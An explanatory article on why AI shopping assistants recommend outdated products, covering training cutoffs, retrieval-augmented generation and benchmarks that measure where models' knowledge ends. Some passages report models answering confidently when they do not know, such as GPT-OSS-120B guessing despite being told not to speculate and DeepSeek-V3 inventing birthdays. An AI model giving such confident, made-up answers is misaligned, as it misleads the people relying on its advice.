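# Grounding AI Recommendations in Current Data: What to Do When a Language Model's Market Knowledge Is Out of Date

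## What a model remembers and what it can look up

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. It learns to do this from a very large collection of existing writing that stops at some date. People then use the model for months or years afterwards, including to decide what to buy in markets where new products appear, prices move and shops sell out. Developers try to make up for the missing information by connecting the model to a search engine, a product database or a shop's listings, so that it can read current text before it answers. The quality of the advice then depends on what the model learned in training, what it fetches, and which of the two it uses in the answer.

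Several assistants built this way appeared in late November 2025. Fortune (2025) described a free ChatGPT tool that generates personalised buying guides, and reported that more than one in three US consumers had used AI to help them shop online. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* announced product listings, comparison tables and prices from across the web in its Gemini app. Stevie Bonifield tried four such assistants for The Verge in *My AI shopping assistants are stuck in the past*, published on 27 November.

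Bonifield already had two current watches in mind, the Google Pixel Watch 4 and the Garmin Vivoactive 6, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot for a good smartwatch to go with a CMF Phone 1, an Android phone from the company Nothing. ChatGPT spent about ten minutes asking which features mattered and showing a dozen or so products to rate, then ranked the Vivoactive 5 first, one generation behind the Vivoactive 6. Gemini mentioned the CMF Watch Pro 3, a recent watch from the phone's own brand, but filled its comparison chart with three watches from 2022 and 2023. Perplexity suggested the Pixel Watch 4 alongside a Samsung watch from 2021. Copilot picked the CMF Watch Pro 2 instead of the newer Watch Pro 3. When Bonifield asked again, this time for the best "current" watches, all four suggested the Watch Pro 3 but still included older models.

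The test covers only one shopper, one product and two phrasings, and Bonifield presents it fairly. The first question did not ask for the latest model, and the older watches were still on sale, often for less, and might suit some buyers. The complaint is that buyers who have never heard of the newer watch cannot weigh the savings on an older one against what they would give up. Bonifield can only guess at the cause, suggesting that the product data may be a couple of years old or that newer watches may have fewer reviews. The answers to the second phrasing count against the simplest version of the first guess, at least for the Watch Pro 3, because all four assistants could evidently access information about that watch. An old product can enter an answer from the model's training or from an old page that the assistant has just fetched, and the test does not show which happened here.

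### How facts get into a model, and when they stop

During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the right piece a little more likely next time. If the text repeats a fact often enough, the adjusted weights make the model likely to produce that fact. Researchers call what a model stores in its weights its parametric memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Given the words "The Sun" and no document to read, BART, a model with 400 million weights, completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

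A language model doesn't store a fact as a single entry in its weights, so nobody can open the entry and correct it, or see which book or web page it came from. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) name expensive updates and the difficulty of tracing a fact's origin as the basic limits of a purely parametric model.

The training cutoff, or knowledge cutoff, is the date after which the developer added no more text to the training data. The declared date can differ from the date at which the model's knowledge of a subject actually drops off. Release comes later because the developer still has to train, tune and test the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the release began on 3 September, four months later. Models then stay in use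 for much longer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model's training data end in June 2026, it was released on 1 September 2026, and it will be retired no sooner than 1 September 2027. By then its market knowledge will be at least fourteen months old.

Switching to the newest model shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. In early December 2026, OpenAI's *Compare models* page listed knowledge cutoffs of 18 May and 1 June for its two latest models, and Anthropic listed June 2026 for all four of its current ones, so a shopper using any of them to choose Christmas presents was relying on knowledge about half a year old. Many products run on older models. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic was still selling Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a knowledge cutoff of February 2025, at a tenth of the newer model's price. A company building a shopping adviser has an obvious reason to choose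 the cheaper model, and its customers may never learn which one they are using.

### One question, with and without search

Suppose someone asks: which graphics card should I buy? (A graphics card is the part of a computer that draws the images in games.)

A model working closed-book has only the question and its weights. It will probably ask about budget, or name the cards that reviewers praised in its training text, at the prices usual at the time. It can't name a card launched after its training cutoff, except as a rumour, because there were no reviews of it yet. The answer reads the same whether the weights are two months or two years old.

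When the same model has a search tool, it first writes a request, such as a search for recent graphics card reviews. The software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer based on the question and the results. Fetching outside text in this way is called retrieval. Tool use is the broader term for a model sending requests to other software, such as a search engine, a price feed or a retailer's stock database. OpenAI lists web search as a tool that GPT-6 Astra supports, separate from the model itself. Two shops could therefore build advisers on the same model, but if only one enabled search, only that shop's adviser could look up this week's cards.

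Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems answer from retrieved text as well as from their weights. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort these systems by who controls the steps. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the steps in advance. For example, every question might trigger one search of the retailer's catalogue. In an agentic system, the model chooses as it goes whether to search, what to search for, and how often. To answer the graphics card question, it might look up which cards are on the market, read reviews of the likely ones, and check prices for the two that remain.

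An answer is grounded when each factual claim in it rests on an identifiable, dated source. The claim "This card costs $600" is ungrounded on its own, but adding the shop's name, the listing and today's date would ground it. Retrieval alone is not enough, because a system can fetch five good pages and still name a card from its weights.

Search does not remove all errors, because a fetched page may itself be wrong. *AI Shopping Assistants Struggle with Outdated Product Recommendations*, the aggregator Feedbagel's summary of Bonifield's article, lists the Pixel Watch 4 and the Vivoactive 6 among the outdated watches that the assistants recommended. They were actually the current watches that Bonifield wanted. An assistant that trusted the summary could cite it as a source for this false claim.

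### Where the idea came from

The term RAG comes from the 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research. They joined BART to an index of Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. One network turned the question into a list of numbers, another had already done the same for every passage, and the retriever picked the passages whose numbers matched the question's best. BART then judged possible answers with each passage in view, and the system combined the results. In the simpler of their two versions the rule is

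p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y a possible answer and z a retrieved passage, and the sum runs over the best-matching passages. The factor p(z | x) is the weight the retriever gives to a passage. The factor p(y | x, z) is the probability that BART writes the answer after reading it. An answer scores well when passages that fit the question make it likely.

BART's own weights produce that last factor, so parametric memory still affects the answer when the system retrieves passages. On one set of questions, the system got 11.8% right when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. That helps with trivia, but in a shopping adviser the same mechanism could put last year's product into an answer based on this year's pages.

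Lewis and colleagues tested whether they could update their system's knowledge by swapping the documents it searched. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the system who held each post, once with an index of Wikipedia from 2016 and once with an index from 2018. With the 2016 index, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 index, it correctly named 68% of the 2018 leaders. Replacing the documents brought the system up to date without any retraining.

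In *Mind the Gap*, a DeepMind team (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how well language models without access to outside documents predict text newer than their training data. The team trained two models of the same size on equal amounts of text, one with text only up to September 2017 and the other with documents from 2018 and 2019 included. They then tested both on unseen documents from those two years. The older model's perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, was 6% to 16% higher, depending on the collection, and the gap widened as the test documents got further from the end of its training data. A version of the older model with 60% more weights predicted better overall, but its performance declined just as fast over time.

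The losses grew fastest on proper nouns and numbers. Lazaridou and colleagues also tested words that were new or had suddenly become common. Perplexity was about 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document and about 76 the second time, if the first was still in the model's context, because the model could then copy the word.

When models had to answer from memory who held a given government office in 2019, they did markedly worse the earlier their training text ended. When they were asked about 2009 news stories and given the story to read, a model trained up to the end of 2008 scored exactly the same as one trained up to the end of 2009. These were small models, with 287 million weights in the main experiments, working with news and scientific abstracts, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a 2026 model would recommend hardware. The contrast between recalling and reading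 is more likely to carry over, because a model of any size cannot recall a product name that did not exist when its training text ended.

### Four kinds of market fact

Names and numbers are most of what a shopping answer contains, and they go out of date at different speeds.

The range of products on the market changes in jumps. The Pixel Watch 4 was Google's newest watch when Bonifield ran the test and for months afterward, so during that time a model could have been right without looking anything up. Google announced a successor on 12 August 2026 in a post by Shah (2026), *Pixel Watch 5*. A model with a June 2026 cutoff has no record of that announcement.

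Prices vary by seller and change over time. A language model learns at best a rough sense of past prices from training, which is enough to tell a $100 watch from a $400 one but not to judge whether today's offer is a bargain. Bonifield liked Copilot's shopping sidebar partly because it showed a price history, the kind of information that comes from a database rather than a model's weights. Price also affects whether an older product is worth buying at all, so a wrong price can undermine otherwise sound advice.

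Information about stock goes out of date fastest. Stock differs from shop to shop and can change within the hour, and little of this information gets into training text. On request, Google's automated caller phones nearby shops to check what they have. Bonifield tried it for Garmin watches and after fifteen minutes got an email reporting that none of the shops it had called sold them. No model could have produced that current information from memory.

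Some claims in a product comparison last longer than others. The Pixel Watch 2 has less battery life, an older processor and thicker bezels than the Pixel Watch 4, and that will still be true in ten years. But a single launch or price cut can change which watch is "the best watch for this phone", because that depends on every watch on sale and what each one costs. A chart like the one Gemini drew up may be correct in every cell and still mislead the buyer because it leaves out the best watch.

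### Stale answers and invented ones

In July 2026 it was correct to call the Pixel Watch 4 Google's newest watch. By September that answer was stale, meaning it had once been true but no longer was. An invented answer, which researchers usually call a hallucination, was never true. It might name a watch Google never made or a price no shop ever charged.

Invented claims and stale ones look alike on the screen but need different checks. A search for an invented watch should turn up nothing, but a search for a stale claim turns up plenty of honest reviews that support it, all of them old. A checker therefore has to look at when a source was written, not only whether it exists.

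Some cases sit between the two. A closed-book model that quotes a price for a graphics card launched after its cutoff is inventing the figure, but it lacks the real one because of the cutoff. The watches in Bonifield's test were real, and each was reasonable to mention. The Vivoactive 5, for example, was in shops and might have suited someone saving money. Its place at the top of the list may have been out of date, but confirming that requires knowing when the Vivoactive 6 came out and how recent the assistant's knowledge was.

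## Finding the date where a model's knowledge ends

Garmin's launch dates are public, so anyone can check when the Vivoactive 6 came out, but finding out how recent a model's knowledge of watches is takes more work. Asking the model is unreliable. Yesilyurt (2026), in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)*, compiled the dates that developers publish and used models' own answers only as a last resort, citing a warning from the maintainers of Alibaba's Qwen models that nobody trains the models to identify themselves. A developer's declared cutoff is a better guide, but it is a single date for every subject the model learned. Three research teams have instead measured the effective cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge of a subject drops off in tests.

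### Old and new versions of the same page

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defined the effective cutoff and introduced a way to estimate it without asking the model any questions. The paper gives the example of someone who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that the tax rules it learned date from 2022. The method relies on changes in web pages over time. Wikipedia's article on Liverpool was worded a little differently in 2018 than in 2021, and a model trained many times on the 2018 wording will predict that wording slightly better.

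The Johns Hopkins University team took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the opening of each version through a model and recorded the perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They did the same with New York Times articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020, to cover text that accumulates instead of being revised.

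Three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of training text, best predicted the Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted the versions from the middle of 2019, almost four years earlier.

The training text of these models is public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. They searched the text for copies of the Wikipedia articles and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from before 2023. Much of it came through Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes large batches of saved web pages, known as dumps. A dump made in 2023 contains many pages that haven't changed since 2016, so a developer who adds the newest dump to update a model also adds a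 lot of old text.

Developers try to remove repeated text, but their programs miss copies that differ in small ways. C4's developers kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage, yet Cheng and colleagues still found pairs of documents in the collection that differed only in their spacing. Another collection excluded everything from Wikipedia's own site but still contained copies from other sites. Each surviving copy is one more training example of the old wording. Removing duplicates can also make a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pile's developers deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Without the extra copies, the effective cutoff moved to an earlier date because older copies from the web made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

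Product information probably has the same imbalance, though Cheng and colleagues did not test it. Far more has been written about a graphics card that spent two years at the top of buying guides than about one launched a month before the developer stopped collecting training data.

In the RedPajama result, what the model had learned from those articles leaned towards the 2019 versions, though it could still have learned some things about 2022. A quiz about recent news could miss that lean. The method is also fairly robust. Models of very different sizes trained on the same data gave the same date, and 100 articles a month were enough. But it needs the probability that the model assigned to each piece of the text, which few commercial developers give outsiders.

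### A quiz about the news

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates where a model's knowledge ends using only the model's answers to questions. The team at the University of Lodz had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, then chose 1,713 by hand. They wanted answers that nobody could have known before the news broke, such as the date on which Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive, so they ruled out answers like the date of the Jewish New Year.

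That left about seven questions for each week. The team told every model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. Another model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

To find the cutoff, Pęzik and colleagues put the grades in date order and ran a changepoint algorithm. The algorithm cuts the series into stretches, each with its own average grade, and looks for the cuts that make the following total as small as possible:

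total = (how far the grades stray from the average of their own stretch) + (penalty × number of cuts)

The penalty stops the algorithm from cutting the series into tiny pieces. The algorithm makes a cut only if the model's performance before and after it differs enough to outweigh the penalty. The number of cuts doesn't have to be set in advance, so the method can find several drops in one model's performance.

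| Model | Drops found | Average grade in each period | Refusals in each period | Declared cutoff | Cutoff the model gave for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024, January 2025 | about 1.7 before the drops | 6.5% before, 77.0% after | November 2024 | late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | 28.7%, 46.8%, 95.1% | January 2025 | April 2024 |
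| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | 5.9%, 32.2% | July 2024 | September 2021 |

All three models place their own cutoff too early, and GPT-OSS-120B is off by two years even when compared with the measured date. For xAI's Grok-4, the declared date fits the results well. Its grades stay high until late 2024, then fall sharply within a few weeks while refusals rise sharply.

Claude Sonnet 4's average grade has an extra drop almost two years before the model's declared cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have finished a first round of training on data up to early 2023 and then added a thinner selection of later text. But in their results, eleven models from nine companies have their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and it would be odd if all nine had ended a stage of training just then. A shared cause seems more likely, perhaps a change in the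 questions or in the web text that all these companies collect. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, since Grok-4 shows no drop in those weeks. The fall in December 2024, when Claude's average grade sank almost to zero, is much firmer evidence of where its knowledge ended.

GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, would worry a shop most. Its knowledge fell away ten months before the declared date, yet it still tried to answer about two thirds of the later questions, despite being told not to speculate. Models differ widely in how often they refuse such questions because of their training. After their last drop in knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of questions, while the small Gemma 3-4B refused only 13%.

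Refusals also make the date harder to estimate. A model that has learned to decline questions about recent events may decline some it could have answered, which makes its knowledge seem to end earlier than it does.

### A slope between two dates

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) removed that problem by making the model choose. Li, Wan and colleagues built the test for investors, whose worry is the opposite of a shopper's. Someone trying out a trading strategy on last year's prices needs a model that doesn't already know how the year turned out.

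The team, at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. Each of the 45 months has 200 questions, 100 in English about the US market and 100 in Chinese about the Chinese market. A typical question asks on which of four days in August 2024 the S&P 500 share index closed lowest. The model answers each question three times, each time in a fresh conversation without search, and must pick an option. Guessing would score 25%.

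Li and colleagues first check that the model does significantly better on earlier months than on later ones, and better than guessing. If so, they fit a curve with three parts: a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. They call the last month of the high plateau the Transition Start and the first month of the low plateau the FinCut Boundary. Between the two, the curve is

accuracy(t) = low + (high − low) × (Boundary − t) / (Boundary − Start)

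where t is the month. A computer tries every permitted pair of months, works out the best plateau heights for each pair, and keeps the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Suppose a model scores 78, 80, 79, 60, 45, 30, 31 and 29% over eight months. The best curve has its Start at month 3 and its Boundary at month 6, with plateaus of 78.4% and 29.6%:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
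|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy (%) | 78 | 80 | 79 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| Fitted curve (%) | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 62.1 | 45.9 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.6 |

The squared errors add up to about 11. Moving the Start back to month 2 raises the sum to about 129, and every other placement raises it further. So the decline begins after month 3 and is complete by month 6. A developer who had to declare a single cutoff for this model could justify any date between those two months.

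To see how much a date depends on the questions chosen, Li and colleagues repeat the procedure 1,000 times with randomly redrawn questions. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the Boundary always fell within a month of June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, most dates fell between July 2024 and April 2025, so its official Boundary of February 2025 is a rough estimate.

The slope can last for months. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, has its Boundary in June 2026, the same month as its declared cutoff. Li and colleagues count that as agreement, but the Boundary is the bottom of the slope, and the model's accuracy on financial questions began to fall after October 2025, eight months earlier. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began to fall after November 2025 and reached its Boundary in June 2026, with the declared cutoff of 16 February 2026 about halfway down the slope. The Start is the more useful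 date for a buyer's adviser because the model is missing facts from then on.

To check that the later questions were not simply harder, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, released before the months the questions covered. Between the first four and the last four months of the test period, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points, while the older models' accuracy fell by 4. For at least some models, the dates also matched a drop in accuracy on a different task. When asked to recall the quarterly earnings of 50 large US companies, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87% of the time on results published before its Start and 31% of the time on those published after its Boundary. Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, a drop no larger than an older model's on the same questions.

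The Boundary also varies by type of information. For Haiku 5.5 it comes in March 2026 for movements of whole markets, in June for industries and supply chains, and in August for economic data and policy. GPT-6 Astra's dates are closer together, from May to July. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a measurable Boundary only for economic data and policy, with no significant decline in accuracy on the other three types. Its overall accuracy averages about 35%, not far above guessing, so its accuracy on those types was probably too low to fall much. Prices of individual assets seem to be a weak spot more generally, since Haiku 5.5 has no detectable decline there either. The price of a particular computer part may also be something the model never learned well enough for a cutoff to matter.

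In a further experiment, the team allowed five models to say "I don't know" to the questions from January to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra answered fewer than 4% of them and got 98% of those right. When it had to choose an answer, it had been right on 54% of all the questions, about twice the rate of guessing. A test that lets a model decline measures both what it has learned and how sure it has to be before it answers, which is a reason to interpret the news quiz cautiously.

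### The dates that developers publish

Some developers publish two cutoffs for the same model. Anthropic defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and lists the end of the training data separately. For Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the data. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. When a developer stops collecting data in July, the web has plenty of reviews of a product released in January and perhaps only a few of one released in June.

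A date without a label can therefore mislead by several months. Anthropic's help page gives August 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data, but Yesilyurt lists that month as the model's reliable date and January 2026 as the end of its data. OpenAI's model pages give a single date. Its training summary for GPT-6 Astra, which Li and colleagues cite, mentions some data collected as late as 6 August 2026, three months after the declared cutoff. This may be why the model did better on facts from May than the declared cutoff would suggest.

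Google's documentation for Gemini 3.8 Flash lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 in general, but January 2025 for some subjects. A shop that builds on this model would have to test whether its products fall under the earlier date.

The declared cutoffs in the table come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's model pages and the developers' dates that Li and colleagues collected. Ages are measured from the cutoff to early December 2026. If the developer gives no day, the cutoff is taken as the end of the month.

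| Model | Declared cutoff | Measured Boundary in FinCutBench | Age by the declared date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | – | 5 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's two newest models | 18 May and 1 June 2026 | – | just over 6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (some subjects: January 2025) | March 2026 | 8 months (22 months) |
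| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | nearly 10 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | 21 months |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | none found | June 2026 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | none found | March 2026 | – |

A recent release date doesn't guarantee recent knowledge. Yesilyurt notes that when Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, its declared cutoff was January 2025, the same as for models Google had released more than a year earlier. Several blogs wrongly gave the cutoff as January 2026.

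### Measuring the cutoff in one's own market

None of these tests covers watches or graphics cards, and a model's knowledge ends at different dates for different subjects, so a date measured on financial data is a weak guide for these products. A developer can run a small version of the same test through a model's API, the interface other software uses to send it questions.

1. Collect dated facts from the market, starting about a year before the declared cutoff and running to the present. Launch prices, memory sizes and battery ratings work well. Whether Google brought out a watch in August does not, because a model could guess that from earlier years. Date each fact by its first public appearance, which for a much-leaked product may be weeks before the launch. Keep the mix of brands and types of fact about the same from month to month.

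2. Turn each fact into a question with four plausible options. Add a separate set about facts that have changed, such as which watch is the newest in Garmin's Vivoactive line, with the older ones as wrong answers. These can reveal the pull of old text that Cheng and colleagues found in RedPajama. Write the questions in the customers' language. On FinCutBench, GPT-6 Astra scored about 67% on the English questions about the US market and 57% on the Chinese ones about China.

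3. Ask through the API with search switched off and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of a conversation. Such instructions can contain news. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude about events of June 2026 and adds that the model knows of them only from this notice. A tester using the chat app could mistake that for something Claude had learned in training. Ask each question three times in fresh conversations, and require an answer. A second round with "I don't know" allowed will show how readily the model declines.

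4. Give the same questions to an older model whose training data end before the first month of the test. It should score near 25% throughout. If its accuracy also falls, the later questions are harder or the early ones easier to guess.

5. Plot accuracy by month, separately for product names, specifications and prices, and look for the two plateaus. With 20 questions a month, chance alone moves a score of 50% by about 11 percentage points either way, and with 200 by about 3.5. Twenty are enough to see a fall like the one in the worked example, from 78% to 30%. They would not reveal a decline of 10 points, which is all that Gemini 3.8 Flash showed on FinCutBench.

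6. Note the Start and the exact name of the model version, and repeat the test when the provider changes the model. Numbers in a version name can mislead. The "2507" in some Qwen names, for example, stands for a release in July 2025, and Yesilyurt gives the cutoff of those models as 30 June.

A flat curve does not show that the model is up to date. Li and colleagues found no decline for the small Qwen3.5-4B over 39 months, including the month of its release. If the curve is flat near 25%, the model knows too little about the market for the test to find where its knowledge ends.

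Even when accuracy drops clearly at some date, the test may not predict what the model will recommend, because its questions name a product, while shoppers usually describe a need and leave the model to name products. A model might pick the right launch price for the Vivoactive 6 every time and still recommend the Vivoactive 5 first. The test also can't show whether an older fact, such as a price, is still true.

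## Why a model with old knowledge still answers with confidence

When Garmin launched the Vivoactive 6, the language models already in use did not change, so they would go on naming the Vivoactive 5 as the newest watch in the line, as confidently as before. Models can make the same mistake even about launches covered in their training text. The causes lie partly in that text and partly in how developers train models to answer, and researchers have tested some of these causes much more thoroughly than others.

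### Answers that used to be right

*EvoWiki* (2024), a test of changing knowledge, separates facts that changed after a model's cutoff from facts that are entirely new. The two lead to different behaviour. Asked about a new fact, such as "How long does the Pixel Watch 5 battery last?", a model with a June 2026 cutoff may decline to answer because it has hardly seen the name, if at all. Many models did so in the news quiz by Pęzik and colleagues. Asked about a changed fact, such as "What is Google's newest watch?", the model sees no unfamiliar name and answers with the Pixel Watch 4, which every relevant page in its training text supported.

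Suppose Google had cancelled the Pixel Watch 5 the day before announcing it. A model with a June cutoff would have the same weights and answer with the same confidence, but this time it would be right. So its confidence can't show whether a fact has changed since the cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues give a worrying example. They asked Llama 3.1, a Meta model, about factory workers whose blood lead was at the limit the European Union had adopted in February 2024, some months after the model's measured cutoff. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds and expressed no uncertainty.

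A model could learn which kinds of fact tend to expire. Google has regularly launched new watches, so a claim about its newest one deserves some doubt by default. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of such doubt using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It reports that probes score misleadingly well unless they are tested only on years after the cutoff. It is not yet known whether models have a usable internal signal that a fact may be out of date.

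### A thousand old pages and fifty new ones

Now suppose the newer product came out before the cutoff, and the training text contains 1,000 pages that name one graphics card as the best buy and 50 that name its successor. A model that reproduced those proportions would name the old card about 95% of the time, and one that always gave its most likely answer would name it every time. Even if reviewers stopped recommending the old card and published 50 pages a month recommending the new one, the new card would need another 19 months to have as many pages.

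How often a fact appears in training text affects how well a model recalls it, though models don't simply count pages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in a model's training text with how often the model recalled them. The model recalled frequent facts better from early in training, and the link between frequency and recall grew stronger as training went on.

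That result concerns single facts, while a shopper's question involves both an old fact and the newer one that replaced it. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested such pairs with the evolveQA benchmark. The team collected dated announcements from Amazon's cloud service AWS, Microsoft's Azure and the World Health Organization's outbreak reports, and used a language model to find details that changed over time. For example, the number of AWS regions offering the search service Kendra went from four to five to seven. For each of the 12 models tested, the team used only announcements from before that model's declared cutoff, so the model could have learned the newest answer. This left between 717 and 922 questions per model. A second language model graded each answer as current, outdated or wrong, and agreed with human checkers about 96% of the time.

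The results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, one of the better models in the test, show the pattern:

| Subject | Current answer | Outdated answer | Wrong answer | Correct on facts that had not changed | Correct on changed facts when given options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 30% | 43% | 27% | 55% | 60% |
| Azure | 29% | 45% | 25% | 50% | 68% |
| Disease outbreaks | 51% | 31% | 19% | 71% | 73% |

Across all models and subjects, 12% to 51% of answers to open-ended questions were current and 23% to 55% were outdated. After giving an outdated answer, the models picked the current one from a list of options 45% of the time for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for outbreaks. Some of those picks must have been lucky guesses, but the models still seem to have learned many of the newer facts and failed to produce them unprompted. A shopper who asks for a good watch is asking an open-ended question, the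 kind the models answered worst.

Nakshatri and colleagues did not count how often each version of a fact appeared in the training text, so their results fit the frequency explanation but don't prove it. The size of the problem depends heavily on the subject. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on questions about who held a position and kept only cases where the model could produce the newer name when given a hint about the date. The models preferred the older name in just 4% to 10% of these cases.

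New text may also displace old text faster in some fields than in others. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) notes that updated medical guidelines often formalise important changes, which gives doctors a reason to stop citing the old version. By contrast, reviews, forum threads and second-hand listings for an old graphics card stay online for years.

### No clock

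Unless the input gives the date, a model has to infer it from patterns in its training text. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, were among the first to measure how this affects models' answers. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared models' answers with the correct ones for each year, scoring the word overlap from 0 to 100.

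Meta's Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched 2019 best. Its largest version scored 17.2 against the correct answers for 2022, but 55.9 when each answer was compared with whichever year it matched best, so the model was often giving an answer from the wrong year. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five worked examples, raised the 2022 score to 27.4.

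The team also trained the model a little further on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. This raised the score to 27.9 on questions about other topics. Training on answers from random years had no such effect, which suggests that the model had learned to favour its more recent knowledge and had not just learned the format of the quiz.

A later study complicates the idea that a model treats its training period as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the most likely next verb was in the past tense. They defined a model's implied present as the first year for which the present or future tense was more likely. In 13 models not yet trained as assistants, it fell within about ten months of the cutoff on average. They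 also found that, when asked directly what year it was, models trained as assistants gave a year close to their cutoff.

A model's use of tense can imply that the present is near its training cutoff, even when its facts come from years earlier. One likely reason is that almost every sentence has a tense, while only a few pages mention any particular recent product. Van Adrichem and colleagues also used two kinds of question to try to estimate the models' present year from their factual knowledge, but neither gave a clear result.

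### Rewards for guessing

After a model learns from text, developers train it further on how to answer people and compare the results on standard tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these tests encourage guessing. They typically award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and declining would score better.

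One of the researchers, Adam Kalai, asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, which may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

This explanation fits invented answers better than outdated ones. The model that gave Kalai's birthday was guessing, but a model that names last year's best-selling graphics card may not be uncertain. Better grading would therefore help mainly with questions about products the model barely knows. Developers can evidently already train models to decline questions, since GPT-6 Astra declined nearly all the questions about recent months when Li and colleagues allowed it to.

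### The same problem in software

Programmers build on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that their maintainers keep revising. When a better function replaces an old one, the maintainers mark the old one as deprecated, which means programmers should stop using it and it may be removed. Until then, it usually still works.

PyTorch, a machine learning library, replaced its function `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, and replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 such replacements from eight libraries. They cut off each of 28,125 pieces of real code just before the line that used the old or new function, then asked seven models to continue. Among the continuations that used either function, 25% to 38% used the old one.

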